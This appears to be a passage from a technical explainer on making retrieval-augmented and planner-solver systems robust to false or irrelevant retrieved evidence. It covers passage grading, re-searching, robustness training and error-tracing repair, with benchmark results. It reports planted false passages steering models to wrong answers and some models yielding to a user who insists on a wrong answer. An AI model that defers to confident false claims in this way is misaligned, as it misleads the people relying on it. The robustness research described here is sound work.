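Some methods grade each passage before the model uses it. Chain-of-Note, from 2023, has the model write a short note on whether each passage answers the question, then answer from the notes. Self-RAG, from the same year, trains a model to insert markers as it writes that indicate whether it needs to search, whether a passage is relevant and whether the passage supports what the model has written. Corrective retrieval, from 2024, uses a small separate model to score the passages. If all the scores are low, the system discards the passages and searches the web, and if the scores are unclear, it uses both the passages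 and web results.

These methods suit irrelevant and missing evidence, but a false passage that answers the question directly will usually get a high grade. InstructRAG, a related method that has the model explain how the passages lead to its answer, may help only a little. In Quan and colleagues' test with one false passage, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 53% to 54% on Natural Questions and from 38% to 43% on HotpotQA. With Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy on Natural Questions more, from 56% to 66%, but the model still gave the planted answer 31% of the time.

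Strict grading can also discard good passages. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) tested keeping a passage only if a separate model judged that it entailed the proposed answer. This stopped retrieval from lowering accuracy, but it also removed relevant passages. The loss is probably greatest on questions that need several passages, since one passage alone may not entail the answer.

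How a grader rates passages also depends on the labels it was trained on. According to *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), these labels usually come from human annotators, a stronger model's written reasoning, or checks of how a passage affects the model's output. Annotators who judge only whether a passage answers the question would approve the passage about Anne Archer.

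### A fresh search

A second search can find evidence the first one missed. The solver has no tools, so the developer would have to let it send a search request to a worker. The new search has to use a different query or source, or it may return the same false page.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, researchers gave agents a wrong answer as a hint and let them search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. When each search listed 20 results instead of five, the share of answer-bearing documents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

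In a smaller test with 25 or 26 questions per model, the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results. The agents still opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36 to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt worked better. It raised accuracy by 51.0 points over an unhelpful passage for Qwen3.5 and by 22.4 points for Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA.

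Nemotron gained less because it often didn't stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it used all 20 rounds and returned no answer, even though the passage had been in its prompt from the start. Without search tools, it answered 89% of the same questions correctly from the same passages. A planner-solver system may therefore work better if a worker fetches the passage and gives it to a solver that can't search.

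### Whether decisive evidence overcomes a wrong hint

The same paper contains a small test of whether models give up a wrong answer once they have the right evidence. It used nine questions and five models, and ran each prompt twice. Half the prompts included a hint, which was a wrong answer worded as a tentative guess. Each prompt contained either an excerpt that settled the question or a neutral one.

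With the neutral excerpt, Nemotron repeated the wrong hint in 10 of 18 responses, the small Qwen3-4B in 9, gpt-oss in 4 and Gemma in 3. Qwen3.5 never repeated it and mostly abstained. With the decisive excerpt, none of 180 responses gave the hinted answer. This is limited evidence because half of those responses came from prompts without a hint, and the other 90 covered only nine questions. In a follow-up with 16 more questions for Qwen3.5 and 17 for Nemotron, one of 132 responses gave the hinted answer, on an ambiguously worded question.

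Telling the models to verify their hypothesis didn't consistently help. It mostly changed whether they failed by abstaining, repeating the hint or giving another wrong answer.

The paper's main study, with 709 questions and longer evidence, found clear exceptions. A confidently worded hint with a wrong answer lowered accuracy by no more than about two points for Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss, but from 73.2% to 57.2% for Nemotron. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron's accuracy fell to 40.3%. Gpt-oss's fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, more often because it abstained than because it agreed with the user. Decisive evidence therefore overcomes a tentative hint in most models, but not all models use it reliably when the wrong claim is stated confidently.

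### Training on good and bad passages

A developer can train the model to handle bad passages instead of adding a check to each run. Yoran and colleagues generated training examples with both relevant and irrelevant passages, including examples for questions that need several steps. They report that 1,000 examples were enough to make a model robust to irrelevant passages while keeping its accuracy with relevant ones. After training, the method adds no calls to a run, but the training requires access to the model's weights.

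This training may matter less for newer models. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) reports that the gains from elaborate training methods shrink substantially as models become more capable. It attributes this partly to stronger models being better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

Learning to skip irrelevant passages is also easier than learning to reject false ones. Training can teach a model to reject a false passage only when there are signs that it is false, as there were in the matched prompts of the FakeContext-Bench study.

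### Tracing an error through later steps

When a check finds a bad result, the system must also deal with everything based on it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, treats tracing as its own stage, after retrieval, reranking and generation. Tracing requires the system to record where each result came from.

For each finding, ReTAC records the requirement it addresses, its content, the video frames or tool outputs that support it, the step that produced it and the inputs it depends on. If two findings conflict, ReTAC keeps both so that a later check can compare their sources.

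The model then checks the plan, the findings and the reasoning in that order, stopping at the first one that fails. When it checks the plan, it gets the question and the list of tools but not the findings or the answer, so a plausible answer can't distract it from a missing step. This kind of check could catch the plan that included a step for looking up Kennedy's age but not Roosevelt's.

When a check finds a fault, the system can change the plan, collect a finding again or redo the reasoning. It repeats only the faulty part and whatever depends on it. In one example, the model had to give the order in which three objects appeared in a video. It correctly recorded the table at frame 10, the lamp at frame 4 and the stool at frame 16, but answered "table, lamp, stool". The check found that only the order was wrong, so the system redid the reasoning without collecting the findings again.

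Wu and colleagues allowed up to two such repairs per question. The system made at least one repair on roughly 30% of the questions that had needed extra evidence. About two-thirds of those repairs turned a wrong answer into a right one, and fewer than 3% did the reverse. Compared with starting again, repairing only the affected parts took fewer model calls and scored higher with Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5.5, but 0.08 points lower with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Allowing a third repair used more calls and lowered the scores of two of the three models.

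A planner-solver system already has much of the information it needs to check its evidence, because the placeholders show which steps depend on which. In the comic-book run, step 3 used the title from #E2, and step 4 used the article from #E3. If a check rejects *The Rocketeer*, the software can keep Polito's biography, choose another film and rerun steps 3 and 4. The placeholders also show that both mentions of "Dave Stevens" depend on #E2, so the solver should count them as one piece of evidence.

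Nothing in the record shows that #E2 is wrong, so the system still needs a check to start the repair. It could check whether the cited source directly supports the result. When Hu and colleagues gave four models this kind of assessment, the models' accuracy in judging claims rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. In the comic-book run, the system would check whether the biography shows that *The Rocketeer* came from a 1989 comic. If the biography only lists the film among Polito's credits, the title fails the check and the repair can begin at step 2. The passage about Anne Archer would pass because it states the false answer directly, so catching that error would still take a second source or a model that can correctly name the singer.
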